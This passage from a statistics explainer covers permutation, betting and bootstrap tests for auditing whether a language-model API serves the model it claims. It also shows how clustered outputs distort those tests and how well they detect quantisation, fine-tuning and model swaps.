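Shekhar and colleagues avoid resampling by changing the statistic. Their test, cross-MMD, divides each model's outputs into two halves. It computes the difference between the models' average features in each half, then takes the inner product of the two differences. If the models differ, both differences should point in roughly the same direction, which makes the product positive. The product averages zero when the models are identical, because the directions are then unrelated. Dividing the product by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a statistic that follows the standard normal distribution in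 large samples, so the threshold at α = 0.05 is always 1.645.

This test is hundreds of times faster than the permutation test but less powerful, because it uses only the pairs that span the two halves. These are about half of the total, which makes the noise about √2 times as large. The noise in MMD² falls in proportion to 1/n when the models are identical or nearly so, so about 41% more outputs would compensate, or roughly 350 answers from each model instead of 250. The faster test is a poor choice if answers cost money and the permutation test takes only a second or two, but a good one for someone with millions of logged outputs.

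Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025), in *Cheap Permutation Testing*, keep the usual statistic but make the shuffling faster. They divide the outputs into bins, each containing outputs from only one model, and shuffle the labels of whole bins. The program still has to compare every pair of outputs once to add up the similarity scores for each pair of bins, but after that it needs only those totals. With 500 outputs in 20 bins, each shuffle uses 400 totals instead of 250,000 scores. Independent outputs make the bins exchangeable too, so the proof above still applies. Twenty bins allow 184,756 splits, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the power stays close to that of the standard test even if the number of bins doesn't grow with the sample.

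### When more than one version is acceptable

A customer may accept a provider running a model at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. The null hypothesis is then composite, namely that the endpoint matches either the 32-bit or the 16-bit reference. Gao and colleagues test the endpoint against each reference separately and declare a difference only if both tests reject.

This rule needs no correction for running two tests. Suppose the endpoint serves the 16-bit version. The comparison with the 16-bit reference gives a false alarm with probability at most α, and the auditor can't declare a difference without that false alarm. The overall false positive rate is therefore at most α, whatever the result of the 32-bit comparison. The same argument works for any number of acceptable versions.

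Requiring an altered endpoint to fail every comparison lowers power. If each test alone would detect the alteration 80% of the time, both will detect it between 60% and 80% of the time. Declaring a difference whenever either test rejects would be a serious mistake here, because with a large enough sample that rule would flag a provider for using a precision the customer had agreed to accept.

### Many endpoints and many prompts

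Other audits declare a difference if any one of several tests rejects, and these need a correction. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it to test each endpoint on three sets of prompts, each at level 0.01/3, and failed the endpoint if any of the three tests rejected. The probability of failing an endpoint that serves the right model is then at most 3 × 0.01/3 = 0.01, even if the three results are correlated.

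That correction covers the prompts but not the 31 endpoints in the audit. If 31 unaltered endpoints each had a 1% chance of failing, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 27%. A customer of one provider cares about the error rate for that provider, but someone publishing a list of altered endpoints may want to limit the chance that it includes any unaltered ones. To keep that chance to 1%, each endpoint would need an overall level of 0.01/31, or about 0.0003, and a single permutation test at that level needs at least 3,099 shuffles.

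Stricter significance levels also require more outputs. Under a normal approximation from Rauba and colleagues, keeping 80% power at α = 0.05 takes about 1.7 times as many outputs for ten tests as for one, and about 2.4 times as many for 100. The increase is modest because normal tails fall off quickly, so a much stricter level raises the threshold only a little.

### Testing as the answers arrive

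The guarantee for a permutation test assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that testing after every few answers and stopping as soon as the result is significant raises the false positive rate. For a simple comparison of refusal rates, checking ten times at α = 0.05 as the sample grows to 250 would give a false alarm in roughly 19% of audits. An auditor who plans ten checks can use the Bonferroni correction and test at 0.005 each time. An auditor who wants to check after every answer needs an anytime-valid test, whose false positive rate stays at or below α no matter when the auditor stops.

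One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, on terms that would be fair if the models were identical. The auditor declares a difference when the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 units for α = 0.05. In a fair game, the auditor's expected final total is never more than the starting unit, whatever rule they use to stop. So if the models are identical, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, because with a higher chance, stopping at 20 would give an expected total above 1.

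Suppose the auditor suspects that the tested model refuses more often, and sends the same prompt to both models at each step. The money grows by 22% if only the tested model refuses, shrinks by 22% if only the reference model refuses, and otherwise stays the same. With true refusal rates of 20% for the reference model and 28% for the tested model, and independent refusals, the money would take about 350 prompts on average to reach 20 units. A 22% stake is close to the best possible for those rates, so an auditor who had to learn what to bet on would usually need longer.

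*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) turns MMD into a test of this kind. Each bet uses a witness function estimated from earlier outputs, so the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance how the models differ. The kernel must be bounded, or the auditor could lose more than they have on a single unusual output. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives each prompt to both models, scores the two answers for a chosen behaviour and trains a small neural network to place the bets. Its null hypothesis also includes a tolerance, so that a difference too small to matter doesn't eventually count as a change as the auditor collects more answers.

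Watching a live endpoint for months poses a further problem, because the model may be unchanged at first and change later. A bettor who loses most of the money during the quiet period then has to win it back before raising the alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, solve this by adding a fresh unit at every step:

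Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

Mₜ is the total money after output t, and λₜ is the size of the bet. The return rₜ is the new output's score minus the average score of a calibration set of outputs from before any change. The monitor can change its scoring function as it learns, but it must not use the calibration set to choose the function.

While nothing changes, the bets break even on average, so the expected total grows by only one unit per output. A monitor that raises the alarm at 10,000 units will therefore run for at least 10,000 outputs on average before a false alarm. This does not cap the false positive rate, because a monitor that runs for ever will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. The guarantee is approximate because a finite calibration set gives an imperfect average, but Zhou and colleagues found that as few as 30 calibration examples controlled false alarms well.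 On three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, monitors that kept learning detected changes sooner than fixed ones with the same false alarm rate.

A monitor like this can respond to any change in its input stream. If the stream consists of answers to real users, a new kind of question can trigger the alarm even though the model is the same. An auditor who wants to detect only changes in the model should send it prompts from a fixed distribution.

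## When do clustered outputs break the permutation test?

Shuffling the labels gives a valid threshold only if the pooled outputs are exchangeable when the models are identical. Independent outputs from identical models are exchangeable, but an audit's outputs often depend on one another. For example, ten answers to one question have more in common than single answers to ten questions. If the shuffling doesn't account for this dependence, the shuffled samples can vary too little, which causes false alarms, or too much, which causes the test to miss real differences.

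### Where clusters come from

A cluster is a group of outputs that share a source of variation, and in most audits the main source is the prompt. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) sampled 23 models 50 times each on 390 prompts. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers by two different people.

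Paraphrases of one question also form a cluster, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) words each question in six ways but treats the whole question as the unit. Turns in a conversation are clustered too, because each reply depends on everything before it, and one early misunderstanding can affect twenty turns.

Random seeds and caching can turn several requests into a single draw. A seed fixes the random numbers that pick the tokens, so an auditor who sends the same seed with every request may get the same text each time. Semantic caching, in which a server reuses a stored answer for a request that resembles an earlier one, can have the same effect. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints in 2024, the provider Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching.

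Outputs collected on the same day can share a software version or a temporary fault. Gao and colleagues aimed to query each endpoint within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests caused delays. Their Wikipedia answers from Groq's Llama 3.1 8B endpoint were collected from 1 to 26 August.

### How much is a clustered sample worth?

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outputs in a cluster are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. It is 0 if knowing the cluster tells you nothing about the output, and 1 if all the outputs in a cluster are the same. With m outputs in each cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

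design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. Here are four ways to spend 250 completions when ρ = 0.2:

| Prompts × completions per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent completions |
|---|---|---|
| 250 × 1 | 1 | 250 |
| 125 × 2 | 1.2 | 208 |
| 25 × 10 | 2.8 | 89 |
| 10 × 25 | 5.8 | 43 |

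Values of ρ measured on language models are often higher than 0.2. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, five times each and recorded whether each answer named a person. With 20 answers per question and ρ = 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Repeating the same questions more times would add little, because the answers to each question can be equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent answers, or about 465 across all 120 questions.

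When models judge the same item repeatedly, the correlation can be even higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, where ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Rare failures also cluster by prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety evaluation with 328 prompts and five answers per prompt, in which 4 prompts produced a failure. At most 20 of the 1,640 answers (1.2%) can have failed. At that rate, independent failures would seldom occur twice on the same prompt, but about half of the answers to one of the four prompts failed.

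### When each model answers its own prompts

Suppose an auditor compares two identical models by drawing 25 random prompts for each, separately, and collecting 10 completions per prompt. Suppose also that refusals have a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.2. By chance, one model will get more of the prompts that provoke refusals, and each of those prompts affects 10 completions. The variance of the difference in refusal rates is therefore 2.8 times what it would be with 250 independent completions from each model.

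Shuffling completions individually scatters each prompt's ten completions over both samples, so the shuffled differences vary only about as much as they would if the completions were independent. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.96 standard deviations of these shuffled differences. The true standard deviation is √2.8 times larger, so the threshold is only 1.96/√2.8 = 1.17 true standard deviations, and the observed difference exceeds it by chance about 24% of the time.

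A kernel test has the same problem. If the kernel is 1 when both answers are refusals and 0 otherwise, the biased estimate of MMD² is the square of the difference in refusal rates, so the false positive rate is again 24%. The rate rises with more features, because the excess variance adds up over all of them. For 10 independent features with equal variances and the same ρ, it would be about 77%, and for 50 it would be over 99%. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the actual variance and the variance under shuffling shrink together and their ratio stays at 2.8.

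The auditor should shuffle whole prompts instead, keeping each prompt's ten completions together. Each shuffle pools all 50 prompts and randomly assigns 25 to each model. Because the prompts are drawn independently, these groups of completions are exchangeable if the models are identical, so the usual proof of the test's validity applies. The kernel has to compare answers to different prompts because the two models have no prompts in common.

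The permutation test is valid in the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, even though they also have 25 prompts and about 10 completions per prompt. Those 25 prompts make up the whole prompt distribution, and each completion's prompt is drawn from it independently at random. The prompt–completion pairs are therefore independent and can be shuffled individually. The conclusion applies only to those 25 prompts.

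### When both models answer the same prompts

Many audits give both models the same prompts and collect the same number of completions per prompt from each. If each model answers each of 25 prompts 10 times, every prompt contributes 10 answers to each sample, so differences between prompts cancel in the comparison.

Shuffling across all the prompts brings those differences back. It might give one sample 12 answers to a prompt and the other 8, an imbalance that the real samples never have. This makes the shuffled values too large and the test conservative. With the refusal kernel and ρ = 0.2, the false positive rate falls from 5% to 2.8%. With 50 such features, it falls to about 0.2%.

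The high threshold that keeps false positives rare can also hide real differences, especially with a kernel that compares only answers to the same prompt. If a shuffle puts 12 answers to a prompt in one group and 8 in the other, such a kernel treats the imbalance as a difference in behaviour. Suppose the average embedding distances that Qiu and colleagues measured within and between models apply to an audit of this size. With cosine similarity as the kernel, the biased estimate of MMD² would be about 0.0068. The estimate would average about 0.0077 over shuffles across all the prompts, so the test would miss the difference between the models. Shuffling within each prompt would lower that average to about 0.0011, and the test would detect the difference easily.

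To shuffle within prompts, the auditor pools the 20 completions of each prompt and randomly assigns 10 to each model. If the models behave identically on each prompt and the completions are independent, every assignment is equally likely, so the test is exact for any kernel. Wang and colleagues shuffle this way in their test of tool choices.

When an auditor draws a random prompt for every completion, as Gao and colleagues do, the number of completions per prompt is uneven. The shuffles reproduce this imbalance, so the test is valid, but the imbalance adds noise that equal numbers per prompt would remove. This may partly explain why their Hamming test lost so much power when they switched from tokens to characters. Padding makes any two strings of characters look alike, so the imbalance has a larger effect with a same-prompt kernel.

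When each prompt has equal numbers of completions from both models, the standard unbiased estimate becomes biased with a same-prompt kernel, because each completion has only 9 others from its own model to match but 10 from the other model. In the embedding example, the formula gives about −0.0009 for two clearly different models. The bias doesn't affect the p-value if the shuffles stay within prompts, but an auditor who wants to report the size of a difference should compute the estimate for each prompt and average the results.

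Within-prompt shuffling still requires independent completions. Rauba and colleagues, who test one prompt at a time, explicitly assume that the outputs are exchangeable, and a cache would violate that assumption. If an endpoint returns one stored text ten times while the reference model writes ten different texts, the test will probably flag the endpoint, even if the stored text came from the right model. A customer may want to know about the cache, but caching isn't evidence of a different model.

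### Conclusions about other prompts

A significant result from within-prompt shuffling shows that the models differ on at least one of the prompts tested, but not that the difference extends to other prompts. If the tested model refuses more often on 25 medical questions, the auditor can't conclude from this test alone that it refuses more on medical questions in general. With enough completions, the test will detect even a model that refuses slightly more often on 13 of the questions and slightly less often on the other 12.

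To test the general claim, the auditor treats the prompt as the unit. The null hypothesis is that, for a prompt drawn at random, any difference is as likely to go one way as the other. The auditor tosses a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swaps all of the reference model's completions with all of the tested model's. The prompts have to be a random sample of the kind of prompt the conclusion is about, or a plausible stand-in for one.

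This test has a trap. Let dₓ be the difference between the two models' average features on prompt x. With M prompts, the same number of completions of each, and a kernel that also compares answers to different prompts, the biased estimate is

MMD² = ‖(1/M) Σₓ dₓ‖² = (1/M²) [Σₓ ‖dₓ‖² + Σₓ≠ₓ′ ⟨dₓ, dₓ′⟩]

Swapping a prompt's labels reverses the sign of its dₓ. The first sum contains only squared lengths, so it stays the same. The second sum changes, and it is large when the differences point in the same direction on many prompts, which is the pattern the auditor is looking for.

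A kernel that compares only completions of the same prompt removes the second sum. Whole-prompt swaps then never change MMD², so the p-value is always 1 and the test has no power. The same-prompt kernel that Gao and colleagues use suits their question but can't be combined with these swaps.

The kernel needs features that mean the same thing on every prompt, such as whether the answer is a refusal, how long it is or whether it contains a table. The Hamming kernel is a weak choice because answers on different topics, such as banking and French history, share few tokens at the same positions.

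The two tests would give different results for the invented models with opposite refusal rates on medication and lock questions. With enough completions, a test that shuffles within prompts and uses a same-prompt kernel would detect that the models differ. A test that swaps whole prompts and uses a refusal kernel would find no difference, because the differences of +0.4 and −0.4 cancel. Both results would be correct, since the models differ on each question but neither refuses more overall.

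The number of prompts limits how small the p-value can be. With M prompts there are 2ᴹ patterns of swaps, and swapping every prompt at once always gives the same MMD² as swapping none, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᴹ. With five prompts this is 0.0625, so the result can't be significant at α = 0.05 however many completions the auditor collects. With six prompts it is 0.031, so significance is possible.

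Prompts can also belong to larger clusters. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents configure software environments, has 14 families of tasks whose variants share a workspace. Its permutation test swaps the two models' results for a whole family at once and tries all 16,384 possible swap patterns. In a comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 patterns gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.0015.

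Comparing two models on the same questions removes much of this larger-scale clustering, but not necessarily enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) took nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks on MMLU-Pro and measured how strongly the differences in their results correlate within a subject. The median correlation was 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of about 1.9. The highest correlation, 0.036, gives a design effect of about 32.

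*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that two other corrections for clustering, cluster-robust standard errors and bootstraps that resample clusters, tend to underestimate uncertainty when there are few clusters, which produces false alarms. Swapping whole clusters keeps the false positive rate at or below α even with few clusters, if the clusters are independent, but the p-values become coarse.

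### The sneaker experiment

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) found a severe case of this problem in simulated market research. They had ten Mistral and Qwen models play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes. Each shopper read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answered yes or no when asked whether they would want the product too.

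To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker remark into two halves and treated the halves as competing messages. Both halves are about the same shoes, so any significant preference is a false positive. They applied the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each message, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the strength of each preference. At the 5% significance level, both tests gave false positives more than 80% of the time in the worst settings. For individual models, with 50 shoppers and 5 or 10 paraphrases per message, the sign test gave false positives between 31% and 72% of the time for nine of the ten models. The tenth model's output was always yes, so it never showed a preference.

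Both tests assume that the shoppers are independent, but they all read the same paraphrases. If "Do you have sneakers available for purchase?" makes everyone a little less keen, the half that contains it loses votes from all 50 shoppers. Adding shoppers makes the problem worse, because the tests treat each one as independent evidence. With only 10 shoppers, the sign test's false positive rate was at most 32%.

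Their remedy treats the paraphrase as the unit of analysis. For each j, they compute the share of yes answers across all shoppers to paraphrase j of the first message, then subtract the corresponding share for paraphrase j of the second. The test statistic is the average of these differences, and they set the threshold by randomly flipping the differences' signs. With 50 shoppers, the test's rejection rate ranged from 2% to 8% across the nine models.

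None of these is an MMD test, but the remedy is close to one. Its squared statistic equals the biased MMD² for a kernel that is 1 when both answers are yes and 0 otherwise, and its sign flips swap all of a prompt's answers between the two halves. A kernel test that shuffled single answers between the halves could make the same kind of error as the sign test.

### Does their model explain the false alarms?

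Helm and Priebe explain the inflation with a statistical model of how likely each shopper is to say yes. For shopper i and paraphrase j, the log-odds of a yes are

- first message: logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ
- second message: logit(pᵢ) + β + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the shopper's usual probability of saying yes, uⱼ is the effect of the paraphrase on everyone, εᵢⱼ is its extra effect on this shopper, and β is the real difference between the messages.

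This model can't produce the false alarms. Both messages have the same uⱼ and the same εᵢⱼ, so when β = 0 each shopper is equally likely to say yes to either. Any difference between a shopper's answers is then sampling noise, which is independent across shoppers and equally likely to favour either message. The sign test is valid under those conditions (if it drops ties, as it usually does), however strong the paraphrase effects are. In their proof that the test is invalid, Helm and Priebe correctly observe that uⱼ makes the shoppers' yes rates rise and fall together, but they overlook that uⱼ cancels when one message's rate is subtracted from the other's.

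In the experiment, the two halves contain different paraphrases, so their effects differ and don't cancel. Giving each message its own uⱼ and εᵢⱼ corrects the model. Helm and Priebe estimate that the shared effect makes up 39% to 48% of the paraphrase variance for the five models with the most mixed answers. With a share of 45% and no sampling noise, the corrected model predicts that the sign test with 50 shoppers will reject about two thirds of the time. The measured rates for those five models were 54% to 72%.

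The remedy still works after the correction, although the published proof relies on the original model. A random split makes the two halves exchangeable, so each paired difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.

The results with five paraphrases per message need more caution because the smallest exact p-value is 0.0625, so the test should never reject at the 5% level. But Helm and Priebe report rejections, including in up to 67% of trials when they compared sneakers with boots using one Qwen model. They estimate the p-value from random sign flips and don't add one to the count, so sampling error could push it below 0.05. Rounding could also make two equal values look different. Computing the statistic for all 32 sign patterns, with a small allowance for rounding, would avoid both problems.

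This design also allows a better shuffle, which splits all ten paraphrases into two new groups of five. Paraphrase 1 of the first message has no special connection with paraphrase 1 of the second, so they needn't stay paired. There are 252 ways to make the split, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

Helm and Priebe recommend spending a fixed budget on more paraphrases instead of more repeats. With 50 shoppers and 100 answers per shopper to each message, the power for one Mistral model was 49% with 5 paraphrases and 100% with 20. The 49% figure has the flaw just described, but the design effect supports the same advice for any audit that has to generalise beyond its prompts. If an audit only needs to cover a fixed list of prompts, this reason to avoid repeats doesn't apply.

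### Outputs collected over time

Whole conversations are natural clusters, because separate conversations are usually independent. If both models start from the same opening message several times, the auditor can shuffle conversations within each opening. If the user's side is simulated, the simulator should be the same for both models, since a difference between simulators can look like a difference between models.

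Suppose an auditor queries the reference endpoint on Monday and the tested endpoint on Tuesday. If answers vary from day to day, no shuffle can separate the effect of the day from that of the model, because each endpoint was queried on only one day. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* makes the same point about benchmarks, where a sample with one source per category contains no information about how much sources vary. Querying both endpoints every day, in random order, solves the problem. The auditor can then shuffle the endpoint labels within each day or, to generalise to other days, swap them for whole days at a time.

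A continuous log of outputs may have no obvious boundaries between clusters. One option is block permutation, which cuts the log into blocks of, say, an hour each and moves whole blocks between the samples. The blocks must be long enough that outputs in different blocks are nearly independent, and numerous enough to make a small p-value possible. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shuffle bins of outputs to save time, and their method works in the same way if no cluster is split between bins.

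Senanayake and Jeganathan (2025), in *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns*, use block permutation with MMD² to compare regions of tissue in which neighbouring cells resemble each other. Permuting single cells would break up that local similarity, so they permute blocks of cells. They form the blocks by clustering the measured values rather than the locations. An auditor who did this with model outputs would put all the refusals in one block and move them together. Even if the outputs were independent, the shuffled samples would then differ far too much, and the test would miss real differences. The median error rates in their simulations were zero, but the two main types of region had averages of 4 and 10 with a noise variance of about 1, a difference that is easy to detect. For model outputs, the auditor should define the blocks by how the data were collected,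 before looking at the outputs.

The wild bootstrap needs no boundaries. For independent outputs, it gives every pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) its own random sign. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* replaces the signs with random weights that change gradually along the log:

Wₜ = e^(−1/ℓ) Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/ℓ)) εₜ

where the εₜ are independent standard normal variables. Neighbouring outputs get almost the same weight, while the weights of outputs ℓ steps apart have a correlation of only 0.37. Each resampled statistic is

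(1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ WᵢWⱼ [k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − k(aᵢ, bⱼ) − k(aⱼ, bᵢ)]

The product WᵢWⱼ averages nearly 1 for neighbouring outputs and nearly 0 for distant ones. The resampled values therefore keep the extra similarity between neighbours that an ordinary shuffle destroys.

The experiments in that paper used numerical data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. These are the false positive rates at α = 0.05, with ℓ = 20:

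| Samples compared | Ordinary shuffle | Wild bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Both independent | 4% | 1–7% |
| One independent, one dependent | 53% | 5–11% |
| Both dependent | 68% | 6–11% |
| Synthetic sounds | 96% or more | 11–15% |

The ranges in the first three rows cover three versions of the bootstrap, and the best version stayed close to 5% on dependent data. The range for the sounds covers three sample sizes, and the rate fell as the samples grew. The ordinary shuffle did worst on the sounds, where each observation has 20 numbers instead of two. That fits the calculation above, where errors grew with the number of features, but the strength of the dependence also differs between the datasets.

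The guarantee for the wild bootstrap holds only for large samples. It also requires the dependence between outputs to fade quickly as they get further apart in the log, the two logs to be independent of each other, and each log to keep the same distribution throughout. A log that repeats the same prompt every hour violates the condition on fading dependence, and an endpoint that changes halfway through violates the condition that the distribution stay the same.

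### Which outputs to shuffle

The right shuffle depends on how the auditor collected the outputs and what the conclusion has to cover.

| Design | What to shuffle | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh random prompt for every completion | Single completions, each with its prompt | Any |
| Same prompts for both models, conclusion about those prompts | Completions within each prompt | Any, usually same-prompt |
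| Same prompts for both models, conclusion about similar prompts | All of a prompt's completions, swapped between models | Must compare across prompts |
| Different prompts or paraphrases for each model | Whole prompts, dealt afresh | Must compare across prompts |
| Prompts in families, conclusion about other families | Whole families | Must compare across prompts |
| Matching requests share a random seed | Swaps within each matched pair | Any |
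| Several conversations per opening message | Whole conversations within each opening | Any |
| Both models queried every day, conclusion about other days | Whole days, swapped between models | Must compare across days |
| A continuous log | Blocks of time, or the wild bootstrap | Must compare across times |
| One day per model, or cached answers | Collect the data again | – |

Designs often combine several rows, such as paraphrases asked repeatedly over several days. The cluster to keep whole when permuting is then the largest one that the conclusion has to generalise beyond.

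An auditor can check the choice of shuffle by running the whole procedure on data with no real difference. *Measured or Real?* (2026) does this for benchmark comparisons by randomly reassigning the models' complete scores on each question, which makes all the models equal while keeping related scores together. In 200 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, it found at least one false difference 5% to 7% of the time, consistent with the intended 5%. For an audit, both samples can come from the reference model. They should follow the same pattern of prompts, repeats and collection days as the real comparison, with new prompts each time if the design calls for them. At α = 0.05, 200 such runs should produce about 10 rejections, and more than about 16 would suggest that the shuffle is splitting up outputs that belong together.

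## Which known changes to a model do the tests detect?

To measure a test's power, researchers alter a model themselves and count how often the test notices. Gao and colleagues did this in the simulated Wikipedia audits described earlier. The table shows how often the Hamming kernel detected each change with 250 completions from each model:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
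| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

When both samples came from the same model, the test declared a difference 4% to 7% of the time. The detection rates of 6% for Gemma 2 and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B are therefore hardly better than chance.

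The test detected 8-bit quantisation in 79% of audits of Llama 3 8B but only 8% of audits of Llama 3.1 8B, its successor of the same size. The median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues report is therefore a poor guide to how well the test would work on a model they didn't try.

Watermarks were easier to detect than 8-bit quantisation in the smaller models. The watermark adds 2.5 to the model's scores for a favoured set of tokens, which multiplies their odds against the other tokens by about 12. The favoured set depends on the previous token. For the first token of an answer, that is always the last token of the prompt, so the set is the same every time. This probably helps the Hamming kernel, which compares token frequencies at each position.

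### Why the quantisation results vary so much

The prompts mattered as much as the model. These are the detection rates for quantised copies of Llama 3 8B, with the same number of completions per prompt:

| Prompts | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, English | 49% | 11% |
| Wikipedia, Russian | 71% | 24% |
| Wikipedia, German | 71% | 27% |
| Wikipedia, Spanish | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, French | 100% | 100% |
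| Wikipedia, all five languages | 93% | 79% |
| HumanEval (code) | 100% | 32% |

The test would have detected the 8-bit copy about one time in ten using only English passages, but every time using French ones. Gao and colleagues checked whether open-ended tasks are harder to test than constrained ones and found no such pattern, but they don't explain the differences between languages. One possible explanation is that the 8-bit copy switched into or out of English more often, which would change most of the tokens.

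The 4-bit copies were also more damaged than quantised models usually are. On HumanEval, the original Llama 3 8B solved 17% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B solved 67%, but their 4-bit copies solved none. Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, found accuracy changes of at most 2% across six quantisation schemes. Even the 16-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B solved only 39%, a much larger drop than rounding from 32 to 16 bits normally causes. The copies may therefore have differed in more than precision, especially since Gao and colleagues used two software libraries to generate text. If a provider quantised a model carefully, the tests would probably detect the change less often than the table suggests.

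### Temperature, fine-tuning and swapped models

Large changes in temperature are easy to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared samples at temperature 1 with samples at 0.5 or 1.5, the test found the difference in 97% to 100% of audits for all three models they tried. They didn't test smaller changes.

To test whether fine-tuning is detectable, researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B on more Wikipedia passages and another on unrelated programming exercises, using 1,000 examples and a low learning rate. They then tested each saved checkpoint on the Wikipedia task. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected both versions more than half the time. The detection rate rose sooner for the version trained on Wikipedia, but the result for code is more useful to an auditor because it suggests that prompts on one subject can reveal training on another.

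This was full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small matrices added to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Gentle LoRA training was hard to detect with every method in that comparison.

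Replacing a model with one from another family was the easiest change to detect. Gao and colleagues compared completions as characters because the models had different tokenisers. They still detected every such swap in 100% of audits. The tested models included five from OpenAI.

Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. The test distinguished the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of audits when the smaller model was the reference, but in only 53% when the larger one was. The lower rate applies to a provider who sells the large model but serves the small one, which would save money. In the same experiment, the test detected an 8-bit copy of the large model 99% of the time. So a test that reliably detects quantisation can still miss a swap to a smaller model, which matters more to the customer.

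### More completions or more prompts?

Collecting more completions can make up for the power lost by comparing characters instead of tokens. These are the results with characters for Llama 3 8B:

| Completions per prompt | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 38% | 30% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100, with an average of 10 completions for each, and found that power rose with the number of prompts. But the total number of completions also rose, from 10 to 1,000, so this doesn't show that using more prompts is better when the total is fixed.

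A rough calculation suggests the opposite for a kernel that compares only answers to the same prompt. With n completions per prompt, the noise in each prompt's MMD² is proportional to 1/n. Averaging over m prompts divides the noise by √m. If the models differ about equally on every prompt, then

MMD² ÷ noise ∝ n√m

Increasing the number of completions per prompt from 10 to 50 multiplies this ratio by 5. Achieving the same increase by adding prompts, with 10 completions each, would take 25 times as many prompts and five times as many completions in total as using 50 per prompt.

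Assuming that the models differ equally across prompts is optimistic, as the results by language show. An auditor with only a few prompts could easily pick ones on which the models barely differ. The auditor also needs many prompts if the conclusion has to cover prompts outside the test.

Extra reference completions are often easy to get, because the auditor can run the reference model. When Gao and colleagues increased the reference sample from 250 to 10,000 completions and kept the tested model's sample at 250, the Hamming test gained only a little power. An unlimited reference sample could at most halve the noise when the models are identical, because the 250 completions from the tested model still vary.

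The evidence on whether longer completions make changes easier to detect is mixed. In a stricter version of the test, which compared characters, set α = 0.01 and treated two precisions as acceptable, power was generally highest on HumanEval. For the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, it was 45% on HumanEval and 0% on Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues point out that the HumanEval completions were longer, at up to 250 tokens instead of 50. But completions were equally long on UltraChat, a set of chatbot requests, where power for the same copy was only 3%, so the type of task probably mattered more than the length.

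### A re-test that found much less

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the same kernel in almost the same setup. The test's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models was always below 20% and usually close to 5%.

They then simulated a provider who sends only some requests to an 8-bit copy and the rest to the original model. They used the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, for which the test had more power. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, power fell to about 5%, the rate expected from false positives alone. (With a fifth of the answers altered, MMD² is only one twenty-fifth as large as with all of them altered.)

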